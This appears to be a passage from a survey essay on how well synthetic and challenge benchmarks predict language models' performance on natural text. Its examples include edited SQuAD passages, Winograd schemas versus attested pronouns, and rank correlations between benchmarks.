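If a second model's errors were unrelated to the first model's, its accuracy on those 100 questions would fall by about a point, as it would on the full test. The drops on the selected sets are much larger than that, although none of the models in the table helped to select the questions. So the failures are not just random slips by the encoder models. Edits that make a passage hard for BERT and its relatives often make it hard for other models too. But only the full sets show how often these models fail on revised passages in general, and there the loss is usually around 1%.

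Some edits may have spoiled the question, which could lower every model's score. Wu and colleagues gave people 210 of the edited passages that had made encoder models fail, and the readers still found the accepted answer in 86% of cases. If the other 14% were spoiled, and the challenge sets contained the same share, even a perfect reader could lose up to 14% on them, which is more than GPT-4o lost. The true share of spoiled questions is probably lower, because people also make ordinary mistakes, but it could still explain much of the drop for the strongest models.

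AddSent involves a milder form of selection. Using the worst of up to five sentences instead of a random one lowered the models' average F1 by another 10 points. Crowdworkers' F1 also fell by about 10 points, from 89.2 to 79.5. Jia and Liang attribute much of that drop to ordinary mistakes, because the more versions people answer, the more likely it is that at least one answer will be wrong.

Selecting the most damaging inputs can exaggerate an effect without creating it. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context interferes with a model's recall of facts, compared several ways of choosing the irrelevant sentence. It reports the same pattern of effects inside the model whether the sentence was the most damaging one for each example, one of median damage, a random one or a fixed one. The method changed only the size of the damage.

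### Larger losses on harder datasets

Wu and colleagues also applied their method to seven other datasets, this time without selecting for failures. The table shows the average change for 13 language models, again as a percentage of their original scores.

| Dataset | Questions | Average change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Naturally occurring yes/no questions | −3.9 |
| HotpotQA | Need facts from several paragraphs | −4.7 |
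| TyDi QA | Information-seeking questions | −8.6 |
| AdversarialQA (three parts) | Written to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa | −11.0 to −12.7 |
| DROP | Need counting, arithmetic or comparison | −22.2 |

These results are the study's best evidence that ordinary edits can substantially lower models' performance. Selecting edits that made models fail did not inflate the losses, and most of the losses are far larger than on SQuAD. Wu and colleagues conclude that the edits seriously impair models' ability to reason about quantities.

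There are two reasons to be cautious about the DROP result. First, the method checks that the old answer still appears in the passage, but not that it is still correct. If a question asks for the difference between two figures and an editor corrects one of them, the answer changes, but the old answer may still appear in the passage as an unrelated number. The human check covered only SQuAD questions, so the share of spoiled questions in DROP could be higher. Second, the DROP test may be small. Individual models' losses ranged from 7.8% to 43.2%, and several are almost exactly simple fractions, such as a third, a fifth or two ninths, which would be unlikely if each model had answered thousands of questions correctly.

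### Training on synthetic edits and testing on natural ones

If synthetic and natural edits expose the same weakness, training on one kind should help with the other. Wu and colleagues retrained six encoder models with real revisions added to the training data. They also tried 13 kinds of synthetic edit, including misspellings, deleted words and synonyms. Both generally helped on the challenge sets, and the synthetic edits sometimes helped more.

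After training on real revisions, DeBERTa-large improved from 78.5 to 81.5 F1 on the edited SQuAD 1.1 questions, but BERT-large and RoBERTa-large each lost about 3 points. All six models improved on the edited SQuAD 2.0 questions.

Selection could also explain some of these gains. The challenge questions are ones that these models, or others like them, answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. A new model trained only on the ordinary data would make somewhat different mistakes, so it would probably do worse on the original passages and better on the edited ones. Scores moved this way in 8 of the 12 comparisons (six models on two sets). Wu and colleagues compared the retrained models with the ones whose failures had helped select the questions, but a second ordinary run of each model would have been a fairer baseline.

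Earlier work on machine translation had found no such carry-over. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays and inserted them into French, German and Czech sentences. They scored the English translations with BLEU, which measures similarity to a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One French model scored 42.5 on clean text and 17.4 on text with natural mistakes. Training it on words with randomly scrambled letters raised its score on scrambled text from 1.7 to 39.7, but its score on natural mistakes was still only 16.6. Training on natural mistakes raised that score to 36.0.

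The synthetic errors may have been the wrong kind. About a third of the German mistakes that Belinkov and Bisk examined were missing letters, and another third were phonetic. None of their synthetic errors removed a letter. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added random deletions and insertions to the synthetic errors and recovered 20% to 50% of the BLEU lost to natural mistakes. Their method made little difference on Reddit posts, which differ from standard text more in vocabulary and style than in spelling.

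In translation, synthetic training helped when the synthetic errors resembled the natural ones. This does not explain Wu and colleagues' result very well, since scrambled letters look nothing like a Wikipedia editor's rewrite. Perhaps noisy training makes a model depend less on exact wording, or perhaps the way Wu and colleagues chose the questions produced some of the gain. They leave for future research how strongly robustness to synthetic edits correlates with robustness to natural ones. Answering this would require testing many models on the same questions with both kinds of edit, and checking whether the models that do well on one kind also do well on the other.

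### New passages from other sources

A wider test of natural changes uses new passages instead of new versions of old ones. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) followed SQuAD's original procedure to make four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. They tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in models' scores on the new set that their SQuAD scores account for in a straight-line fit.

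| Source of passages | Models' average drop (F1 points) | People's drop (F1 points) | R² with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 |

A change of genre could lower model scores far more than a revision of a SQuAD passage. Human scores suggest that the Reddit and Amazon questions were not inherently much harder.

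Miller and colleagues tried to explain the drops with a calculation close to the one Balkan had in mind for test suites. They measured each model's F1 for each type of answer, such as names or numbers, and weighted the results by how common each type was in the new set. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14. Weighting by how much the grammar of the question differed from that of the passage predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and weighting by the kind of reasoning predicted almost none. Such forecasts fail if the categories leave out what makes the new text difficult.

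The same models were also evaluated on the adversarial tests. SQuAD scores predicted adversarial scores less well than they predicted scores on any of the natural sets, with an R² of 0.73 for AddSent and 0.79 for AddOneSent. These comparisons relate each test only to SQuAD, so they do not show whether a model that resists distractors unusually well for its SQuAD score also does unusually well on the Reddit or Amazon sets.

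### Test questions written by a language model

Language models can now write new tests cheaply, but these tests may not give the same results as ones written by people. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a dataset about negation. Both datasets include edits designed to expose shortcuts. For example, a passage in CondaQA says that a fire destroyed nearly everything except a guitar and a car, and an edited version says that it destroyed the guitar too. A model that ignores what the negation applies to will give the same answer for both versions.

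Prompts based on the instructions for crowdworkers produced few valid questions. Gill and colleagues revised the prompts repeatedly, generated eight questions per passage and filtered them with further model calls. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the resulting DROP questions valid.

Sixteen other researchers compared generated items with human-written ones, without being told which were which, and chose those that followed the guidelines better. They chose the generated items slightly more often in five of six categories. The margin was larger for generated items that both the reviewer and one of the study's authors considered valid, but the study didn't filter the human-written items in the same way.

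For the final test, Gill and colleagues used only valid generated questions on which at least two of three people agreed about the answer. The CondaQA figures below show how often a model answered a question correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions. The DROP figures are F1 scores.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
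|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, all five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, but their ranking was the same. Either version would therefore have worked for choosing a model, but the generated questions greatly underestimated error rates on the human-written ones. HANS, by contrast, greatly overestimated errors on MNLI. Part of the difference on DROP may come from the filtering, because questions on which people disagree tend to be hard.

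Llama was the best model on the human-written version of CondaQA and the worst on the generated one. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. Judging by the percentages, however, the human-written version has only 43 groups of passages and the generated version 44. Llama leads o3-mini by four groups on the human-written version, so a larger test could easily rank the models differently.

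## Winograd schemas and pronouns from ordinary text

Language models do well on Winograd schemas, a collection of deliberately difficult pronoun problems, but a model that can resolve these pronouns might still have trouble with the ones in newspapers and novels. Resolving either kind is part of coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing.

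### Two sentences that differ by one word

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010. His best-known example is this pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Both sentences have the same grammar, so readers presumably work out what "it" means from knowing how objects fit into containers.

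Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain why the sentences come in pairs. Each sentence contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two noun phrases, and the word that differs between the paired sentences changes which one is correct. Any rule that ignores that word, such as "choose the nearest noun phrase", gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. A test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so these rules score about 50%.

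Levesque also tried to exclude easy rules that do use the changed word. He disallowed "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" (or "carcinogenic"), since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out a pair about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast (or slow), since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Both sentences in a pair had to sound so natural that a reader would hardly notice the ambiguity.

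Few sentences meet all these conditions. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the published schemas, managed about three an hour, and schemas rarely appear in existing text.

### The defeat of the challenge

Many pronouns in ordinary text are easy to resolve because only one candidate matches in gender and number. In a Winograd schema, both candidates match in both, so researchers regarded schemas as some of the hardest cases. They expected a program that could solve schemas to handle the easier pronouns too.

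People score around 95% on Winograd schemas, and for years no program came close. In 2016, six systems entered a competition that used 60 pronoun problems from existing text, and the best got 58% right. In May 2019, a fine-tuned language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 schema sentences, and another reached 90.1% that November. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators, concluded that language models had largely overcome it.

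They did not conclude that the models had common sense. Word associations are enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, such as one about whether a tree or a roof has to be repaired. They also cite a 2021 analysis by Elazar and others, in which accuracy dropped significantly after changes to the task, training and scoring meant to remove such advantages. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that the challenge would attract clever techniques for one narrow type of problem that would contribute nothing to understanding language.

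### The challenge set assumption

Even a model that solves schemas without tricks might do badly on other pronouns. Porada and Cheung stated the usual expectation formally so that they could test it. Let C be a challenge set, D another dataset for the same task, and U(θ, C) the performance of system θ on C. The challenge set assumption is that, for any two systems θ and φ,

U(θ, C) > U(φ, C) ⟹ U(θ, D) > U(φ, D)

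The claim is that a system that beats another on the challenge set also beats it on other data for the task. One pair of systems whose ranking reliably reverses on the other data is enough to refute this.

Even if Winograd schemas are harder than ordinary pronouns for two systems, the system that is better at schemas could still be worse at ordinary pronouns, because resolving those may depend on something else.

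### Eleven datasets in one format

Porada and Cheung collected eleven datasets and put them in the same format, a choice between two candidates for what a pronoun refers to, so guessing would score about 50%.

Six of the datasets contain naturally occurring text. OntoNotes covers news, conversations and web pages, and OntoGUM applies nearly the same annotation rules to more genres. PreCo comes from English exams, ARRAU from news and conversations, and GAP from Wikipedia. The sixth, PDP, has only 33 usable items.

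The other five are constructed: the original schemas; a version from the SuperGLUE benchmark; DPR, a similar set with looser conditions; part of Winogrande, a large set of schema-like problems written by crowdworkers; and KnowRef, a set of sentences from internet forums that a program altered.

For most of the attested text, Porada and Cheung took each pronoun's sentence and the two before it. They kept the item if exactly one noun phrase in the passage referred to the same thing as the pronoun and at least one other expression could serve as a wrong answer. If several could, they picked one at random. In an item from PreCo, a man comes home unexpectedly, and his wife hides her lover in the closet of "her" bedroom. The candidates for "her" are the wife and the lover.

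Giving a system the candidates makes ordinary pronouns easier to resolve than they are in a full document, where the system has to find the candidates itself. But it allows a direct comparison with Winograd schemas.

### Where the assumption held and where it failed

The first comparison was with dcoref, a 2013 system that applies ten hand-written steps, such as checking that gender and number agree. Llama 3.1 8B, given instructions but no solved examples, generally did better than dcoref on both constructed and naturally occurring text, as did language models from other families. The assumption held except in some results on the tiny PDP set and with one unreliable prompt.

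In the second comparison, Porada and Cheung tested Llama 3.1 70B, with 32 solved examples in its prompt, against Maverick, a supervised system trained on OntoNotes's coreference annotations. They also tested a combined system that uses Maverick's answer if Maverick finds more than two mentions of the entity in question, and Llama's answer otherwise. Accuracies are in percent, and PDP is left out because of its size.

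| Dataset | Type of text | Items | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Attested | 1,642 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| OntoGUM | Attested | 236 | 84 | 90 | 90 |
| PreCo | Attested | 2,248 | 88 | 94 | 95 |
| ARRAU | Attested | 411 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| GAP | Attested | 832 | 77 | 88 | 91 |
| KnowRef | Altered forum text | 3,061 | 73 | 87 | 77 |
| DPR | Constructed | 558 | 82 | 78 | 85 |
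| SuperGLUE schemas | Constructed | 146 | 77 | 73 | 79 |
| Original schemas | Constructed | 180 | 82 | 71 | 84 |
| Winogrande (part) | Constructed | 209 | 80 | 60 | 81 |

Llama scored higher than Maverick on four of the five constructed sets and lower on every attested set in the table. Some of the differences are small. Llama led by about six sentences on the SuperGLUE schemas, and Maverick led by about 14 pronouns on OntoGUM. But the differences on PreCo, GAP and Winogrande are much too large to be chance, so the assumption does not hold for these two systems.

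The mismatch was even greater for a smaller Llama model that Porada and Cheung fine-tuned on Winogrande and DPR, two datasets of schema-like problems.

Llama's accuracy was fairly stable, at 82% on the original schemas and between 77% and 88% on the attested sets, so its schema score was a reasonable rough guide to its accuracy on ordinary pronouns. Maverick's accuracy rose from 71% on the schemas to between 88% and 96% on attested text, so the schemas were misleading mainly as a way to choose between the two models.

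Maverick's 96% on OntoNotes is partly due to its training on that dataset, whose training and test texts share much of their vocabulary. A version of Maverick trained on PreCo got 71% on OntoNotes, far below Llama's 87%. Whether a supervised system outscores a language model can therefore depend on which annotated text the supervised system was trained on. Familiarity with the dataset explains less of the results on PreCo, ARRAU and GAP, since the OntoNotes version of Maverick wasn't trained on any of them.

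### Memorised schemas and missing features

Porada and Cheung cite an estimate that up to 30% of the original Winograd schema test items could be in the training data of Llama and other language models. But the estimates are close to zero for Winogrande, where Llama had its largest lead, and for OntoNotes, OntoGUM and GAP, where Maverick did better. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

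Another possible explanation is that language models neglect gender and number. Winograd schemas are designed so that these features don't help resolve the pronoun, so a model that ignored them would do no worse on schemas but would make avoidable mistakes in ordinary text.

Porada and Cheung tested this on ARRAU, whose annotators had recorded such features, by adding statements like "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male" to Llama's prompt. Accuracy was 86% without these statements, 87% with gender, 85% with number, 86% with entity type (person, organisation or place) and 84% with the distance between the expressions. Accuracy rose to 99% when they stated the right answer in the same way, so Llama could use information in this form.

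This is a fairly weak test, because the validation set has only 179 items and Maverick led by just 3 points on ARRAU to begin with, but other results in the table agree with it. Maverick had its largest leads on KnowRef (14 points) and GAP (11 points). KnowRef was designed to remove gender and number cues, and GAP collects ambiguous pronouns, such as a "his" that could refer to either King Edward VII or Czar Nicholas II. If neglecting gender were Llama's main problem, it should have been closest to Maverick on these two sets.

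### Substitution

Schemas may also suit language models because one can solve them by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and choosing the more likely sentence. For example, "because the trophy is too large" makes a more likely sentence than "because the suitcase is too large". Language models learn during pretraining to predict likely text, which is close to what this method requires.

Substitution is less reliable elsewhere. In the invented sentence "Anna said that she was tired, and Beth drove home," the pronoun most naturally refers to Anna. But "Anna said that Anna was tired" is odd, while "Anna said that Beth was tired" is fluent, so a model that chose the more fluent sentence would pick the wrong person.

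Porada and Cheung proposed this as a hypothesis but did not test it. They prompted Llama to say what the pronoun referred to and never had it fill in a blank, so any benefit from substitution would have been indirect.

### Entities that a text keeps mentioning

The combined system gives better evidence about where the two systems differ, because it takes each answer from one or the other. On the five attested sets, using Maverick's answers for frequently mentioned entities raised Llama's accuracy by 4 to 14 points. The combined system scored within 3 points of Maverick on each set, so the two systems were about equally accurate on the remaining pronouns. Nearly all of Maverick's advantage therefore came from frequently mentioned entities.

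On the original schemas, using Llama's answers for the rarely mentioned entities raised Maverick's accuracy from 71% to 84%. A schema is only a sentence or two long, so an entity has little chance to become prominent.

The way people write schemas probably adds to this difference. Kocijan and colleagues describe promising ideas for schemas that failed because sentence structure forced a reading. One passage says that Barbara has two sons but Ann has no children, and continues, "Her children are in elementary school." Readers take "her" to mean Ann, although that makes no sense. Schema writers have to avoid such sentences, which leaves them with cases where structure does not settle the answer. Other writers routinely rely on structure and prominence to show what a pronoun refers to, and a system trained on annotated documents can learn these patterns.

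The KnowRef results don't fit this explanation. The combined system scored 10 points below Maverick there, so Llama did worse than Maverick even on the rarely mentioned entities. Porada and Cheung suggest that results on KnowRef resemble those on attested text because its sentences started out as forum posts. That would make the origin of the wording more important than the schema-like format, but they could not identify what in the wording helps Maverick.

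### Convergent validity

Social scientists would call the mismatch between schemas and attested text a lack of convergent validity. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability. Porada (2025) applies this idea to coreference more broadly in a doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*. Porada concedes that the challenge set assumption may oversimplify what researchers believe, but defends it as a description of a common expectation that success on supposedly difficult cases implies success on the rest. Porada recommends treating challenge sets and annotated text as complementary.

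Annotated datasets of ordinary text can also disagree, partly because they define coreference differently. In one PreCo passage, melting permafrost can destroy trees, and trees fall into the holes it leaves. PreCo's annotators marked the two uses of "trees" as coreferring, but under OntoNotes's rules such general nouns usually do not corefer. Porada trained a LingMess model on each dataset and tested both models on PreCo. For general nouns like these, the model trained on PreCo had an F1 score of 70.5, and the model trained on OntoNotes had 12.0. Much of the second model's apparent failure on natural data came from the difference between the datasets' definitions of coreference.

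The ranking of systems can also change between these datasets. LinkAppend, another system trained on OntoNotes, beat the OntoNotes version of LingMess on four of five other datasets but lost on LitBank, a set of literary texts, by 64.3 to 65.5. Porada suggests that LingMess benefited from marking fewer expressions, since LitBank's annotators marked only certain types. The reversal could also be due to chance, because LitBank's test set has only ten documents.

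The two-candidate format avoids most disagreements about definitions, because every item has a pronoun and a marked answer. This makes it harder to dismiss the reversal between Llama and Maverick as a difference in annotation.

### Newer models on attested text

The language models in Porada and Cheung's study date from 2024, but supervised systems have kept their lead in a yearly competition on full coreference resolution, where entrants must find every relevant expression in a document and group the ones that refer to the same thing. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* that traditional systems beat all four entries based on large language models.

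Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026) reported the same result a year later in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, which covered 27 datasets in 19 languages. Three of that year's four language-model entries were fine-tuned, and the fourth relied on a few solved examples. The organisers wrote again that language models may soon challenge the traditional systems.

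A language model that loses this competition may still be good at choosing what a pronoun refers to, because the task also requires finding each expression and keeping track of entities through long documents. Finding the expressions may be a large part of the difficulty. When Porada and Cheung gave Llama a prompt that did not mark the candidates, its accuracy on four of the attested datasets was close to chance.

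On a narrower task, recent language models do very well with pronouns from ordinary text. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, collected 174 uses of "they" and its other forms from Reddit comments. Annotators and models decided whether each one referred to a group, an unspecified person ("any expert") or one specific person. In one comment, the writer is upset about "them" continuing to post on social media but not answering a personal email, and readers can tell only from an earlier comment that "them" refers to a single artist.

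The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right with access to web search. A majority vote among 48 people got 86.2%. Only one person did better than the model, scoring 95.7% on a smaller set of items. To label these pronouns, a model has to work out from context whether each one is singular or plural, which Winograd schemas never require. The results also count against the idea that language models fail to use such features, at least for current models. Hartmann did not test any supervised coreference systems, so the study cannot show whether the ranking that Porada and Cheung found has changed.

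The sample contains similar numbers of all three uses, although plural "they" is by far the most common in practice. Hartmann therefore weighted the results by how often each use occurs, much as Balkan had recommended for test suites. This raised the best model's forecast accuracy to 98.6%, because its weakest category, specific singular "they", now counted for less. Without the weighting, the forecast would have overstated the model's error rate on ordinary comments by a factor of about four.

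Pronouns in real text are sometimes ambiguous, but Hartmann left out those that remained ambiguous even in context, and every item in Porada and Cheung's datasets has exactly one right answer. Hartmann describes an experiment by Shore and colleagues (2025) with templated sentences, some ambiguous and some not. The models could either resolve the clear pronouns accurately or recognise the ambiguous ones, but not both at once. When asked to find what a pronoun referred to, they gave an answer even if the sentence did not determine one.

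## Whether synthetic and natural benchmarks rank models alike

Porada and Cheung tested the challenge set assumption on one pair of systems at a time. With scores for many models, researchers can count how often two test sets rank a pair of models in the same order.

### Computing rank agreement

The most direct measure is Kendall's τ. It compares every possible pair of models. C is the number of pairs in which the same model is ahead on both test sets, and D is the number in which the order reverses. Without ties,

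τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

The four models below are from *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly match an accepted answer.

| Model | SQuAD | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 67.4 | 51.4 |
| FusionNet | 72.9 | 57.8 |
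| BERT-base | 81.5 | 52.6 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.7 | 75.1 |

Four models make six pairs. The two benchmarks rank five of these pairs in the same order and differ only on FusionNet and BERT-base, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Some studies use Spearman's ρ, which depends on how many places each model moves between the two rankings. If d is that number and n is the number of models, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Here two models move by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80, while τ is 0.67. A value of 0.8 is therefore harder to reach with τ than with ρ. Pearson's r, which uses the scores instead of the ranks, is 0.77. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, since a random order on the second test would give a τ of 0.67 or more one time in six.

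### Question answering

Liu and colleagues compared 32 question-answering benchmarks using 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020, half of them pretrained. They trained each approach separately on each benchmark and tested it on other examples from the same benchmark. The results show whether methods that do better on one benchmark also do better on another, but not how a model trained on SQuAD performs on unfamiliar text, which Miller and colleagues studied.

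They called τ high if it was above 0.8, which means that fewer than one pair of models in ten changes order between two benchmarks. Six benchmarks with human-written questions mostly met this standard. The lowest τ was 0.69, between DROP and NaturalQuestions (questions from search logs), and the highest was 0.94, between SQuAD and QAMR (short crowdsourced questions).

Programs can also make questions by deleting a word from existing text for the model to restore. Three such sets, two from children's books and one called LAMBADA, had a τ of 0.85 to 0.88 with SQuAD. ReCoRD, which uses news articles, had a τ of 0.79. It excludes every question that one strong older model answered correctly, and approaches weaker than that model ranked in a different order than on SQuAD. Selecting examples because a model failed them can therefore distort a ranking as well as exaggerate a drop in accuracy.

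The bAbI tasks, short stories generated from a simulated world ("Mary went to the bathroom"), ranked models differently from human-written benchmarks. Most approaches scored close to either 100% or chance, so their scores gave little basis for ranking them. On the simplest task, 18 of the 20 approaches got everything right.

Liu and colleagues then built two synthetic benchmarks to find out what a synthetic benchmark needs in order to rank models as natural ones do. In FuzzySyntheticQA, the passage is 150 random words. The question is a stretch of the passage with the answer removed, some words dropped or moved, and others replaced by related words. A model can answer by finding the part of the passage that best matches the question.

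WikidataSyntheticQA uses facts from the public database Wikidata, written as strings such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". Each question is a fact with one part removed, and the other parts may appear under alternative names, so a model may have to recognise "The River City" as Decatur. When Liu and colleagues left out the alternative names, every approach scored nearly 100%.

### How much of the agreement is general strength?

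All ten pretrained approaches beat all ten older ones on both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions. These comparisons account for 100 of the 190 pairs of approaches. If two benchmarks agreed on all 100 but ordered the approaches randomly within each group, Kendall's τ would still average 0.53.

Computing τ separately for each group removes this effect. The table lists these values, calculated from the published scores with SQuAD as the comparison in every row.

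| Benchmark | Questions | All 20 | Ten older | Ten pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Human-written | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Children's books (common nouns) | Deleted words | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ReCoRD | Deleted words | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| WikidataSyntheticQA | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| FuzzySyntheticQA | Synthetic | −0.27 | 0.78 | −0.24 |

WikidataSyntheticQA contains no ordinary sentences but agrees well with SQuAD within both groups, so a synthetic test can evidently rank models much as a natural one does. The pretrained group still includes small and large versions of the same models, so differences in general strength may explain some of the agreement that remains there.

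FuzzySyntheticQA ranks only the older approaches much as SQuAD does. Perhaps those approaches differed on SQuAD largely in how well they matched words, while the pretrained models differed in other ways. But four pretrained models scored below 1% on FuzzySyntheticQA, about what choosing a random word would give, so their training had apparently failed. Replacing the random words with real Wikipedia passages did not bring the ranking into line with SQuAD's, and the rank correlation (τ) over all 20 approaches was −0.19.

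Agreement between HANS and MNLI depends even more clearly on which models are compared. Across the eight combinations of model and training length in Bandel and colleagues' NLI results, τ between MNLI accuracy and accuracy on the inconsistent HANS items is 0.71. The 100 training runs of BERT-large, which scored nearly the same on MNLI, showed almost no such agreement. Madaan and colleagues found that nearly all of their five NLI benchmarks, including HANS and MNLI, separated larger Llama and Mistral models from smaller ones. That agreement is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure the same thing, because larger models do better on most tests.

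### Tests of compositional generalisation

Synthetic tests have agreed much less well in research on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) compared four datasets. SCAN and COGS are synthetic. In SCAN, a model translates commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions, and in COGS it translates generated English sentences into logical formulas. GeoQuery and Spider contain questions written by people, which a model turns into database queries.

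Each dataset has several splits, or ways of dividing it into training and test examples. A length split, for instance, tests models on longer examples than those in training. Sun and colleagues trained six modelling approaches on 18 splits, with several random seeds each, and calculated τ for all 153 pairs of splits.

The average τ was only 0.22. Random variation between training runs explains some but not most of the low agreement, since a split's average agreement with itself across seeds was 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs reached 0.7, and many of the highest values involved an ordinary random split.

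| Pairs of splits | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Both natural | 0.54 |
| Both synthetic | 0.22 |
| One natural, one synthetic | 0.19 |

The natural splits may agree more easily because GeoQuery and Spider involve similar tasks and 12 of their 28 pairs come from the same dataset, which mixed pairs never do. However, 29 of the 45 synthetic pairs also share a dataset and still agreed poorly, so sharing a dataset is not enough to produce agreement. Most of those 29 are pairs of SCAN splits, so the synthetic result may reflect SCAN more than synthetic data in general.

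Model rankings agreed slightly more between splits of the same dataset that tested different types of generalisation (average τ = 0.38) than between splits of different datasets that tested the same type (average τ = 0.32). For length splits, which Sun and colleagues compared across all four datasets, τ averaged 0.16, so an approach that did well on longer SCAN commands was not reliably better on longer database questions.

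Vocabulary also affected how the models ranked. Pretraining exposes models to most English words, including those that a split leaves out of its training examples. When Sun and colleagues replaced selected words with meaningless strings, pretrained models did much worse, while models without pretraining did not. The τ between model rankings on the original and altered versions was 0.54 to 0.69 on GeoQuery, about 0.6 on COGS and below 0.3 on the SCAN split they altered.

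These values are imprecise, because six approaches make only 15 pairs and reversing one pair changes τ by 0.13. A high value can also depend on tiny differences in accuracy. One SCAN split had a τ of 0.76 with Spider's random split, although five of the six approaches scored about 1% or less on that SCAN split.

### Do shortcut benchmarks agree with one another?

If diagnostic sets for different shortcuts measured a general resistance to shortcuts, a training method that did well on one should do well on the others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined this for methods meant to stop models from using shortcuts. Most of the benchmarks in the paper contain images. In Waterbirds, for example, a model has to tell land birds from water birds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. The score is the model's accuracy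 on the group it classifies worst, such as water birds on land.

In previously published results for 22 methods, scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, another image benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark of this kind:

- Ordinary training should produce clearly lower accuracy on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no failure to repair.
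- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that don't.

To apply the third criterion, they needed a measure of similarity. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on rare groups, which penalises it for using the shortcut. They then compared how probable each model made the correct labels in the worst group:

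K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model) ]

A high K means the shortcut causes much of the difficulty. Two benchmarks with similar values of K should rank methods similarly, and agreement should fall as the difference in K grows. Waterbirds and CelebA (a set of celebrity photos) fit this pattern relatively well. ImageNetBG, in which objects appear against different backgrounds, failed all three criteria.

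MNLI with negation as the shortcut met the first two criteria but failed the third. Its K was −0.15, so penalising the shortcut made the correct labels slightly less probable. But the third test is weak for MNLI because K depends on the model. Bell and colleagues note that values from their image model and from BERT are not comparable, and only one other benchmark in the study used text. They also note that MNLI's creators never intended it for this purpose.

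They recommend measuring K on one's own data and choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight test datasets. The gains were often small. On Dollar Street, a dataset of photos of household objects from around the world, the chosen method's worst-group accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 58.7% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks.

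### Comparisons with current language models

Synthetic tests are especially common for long documents, because a program can make them any length. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must find one fact inserted into a long, unrelated text. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared such tests with realistic tasks like summarising legal documents and answering questions about novels. It tested 35 instruction-tuned models on inputs of about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

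None of the synthetic tests had an average ρ above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. On the original needle test, most models scored either 100% or close to zero, much as on bAbI. Versions with several misleading needles separated the models better and correlated more strongly with the realistic tasks. Question answering over a mixture of relevant and distracting Wikipedia passages had an even stronger correlation.

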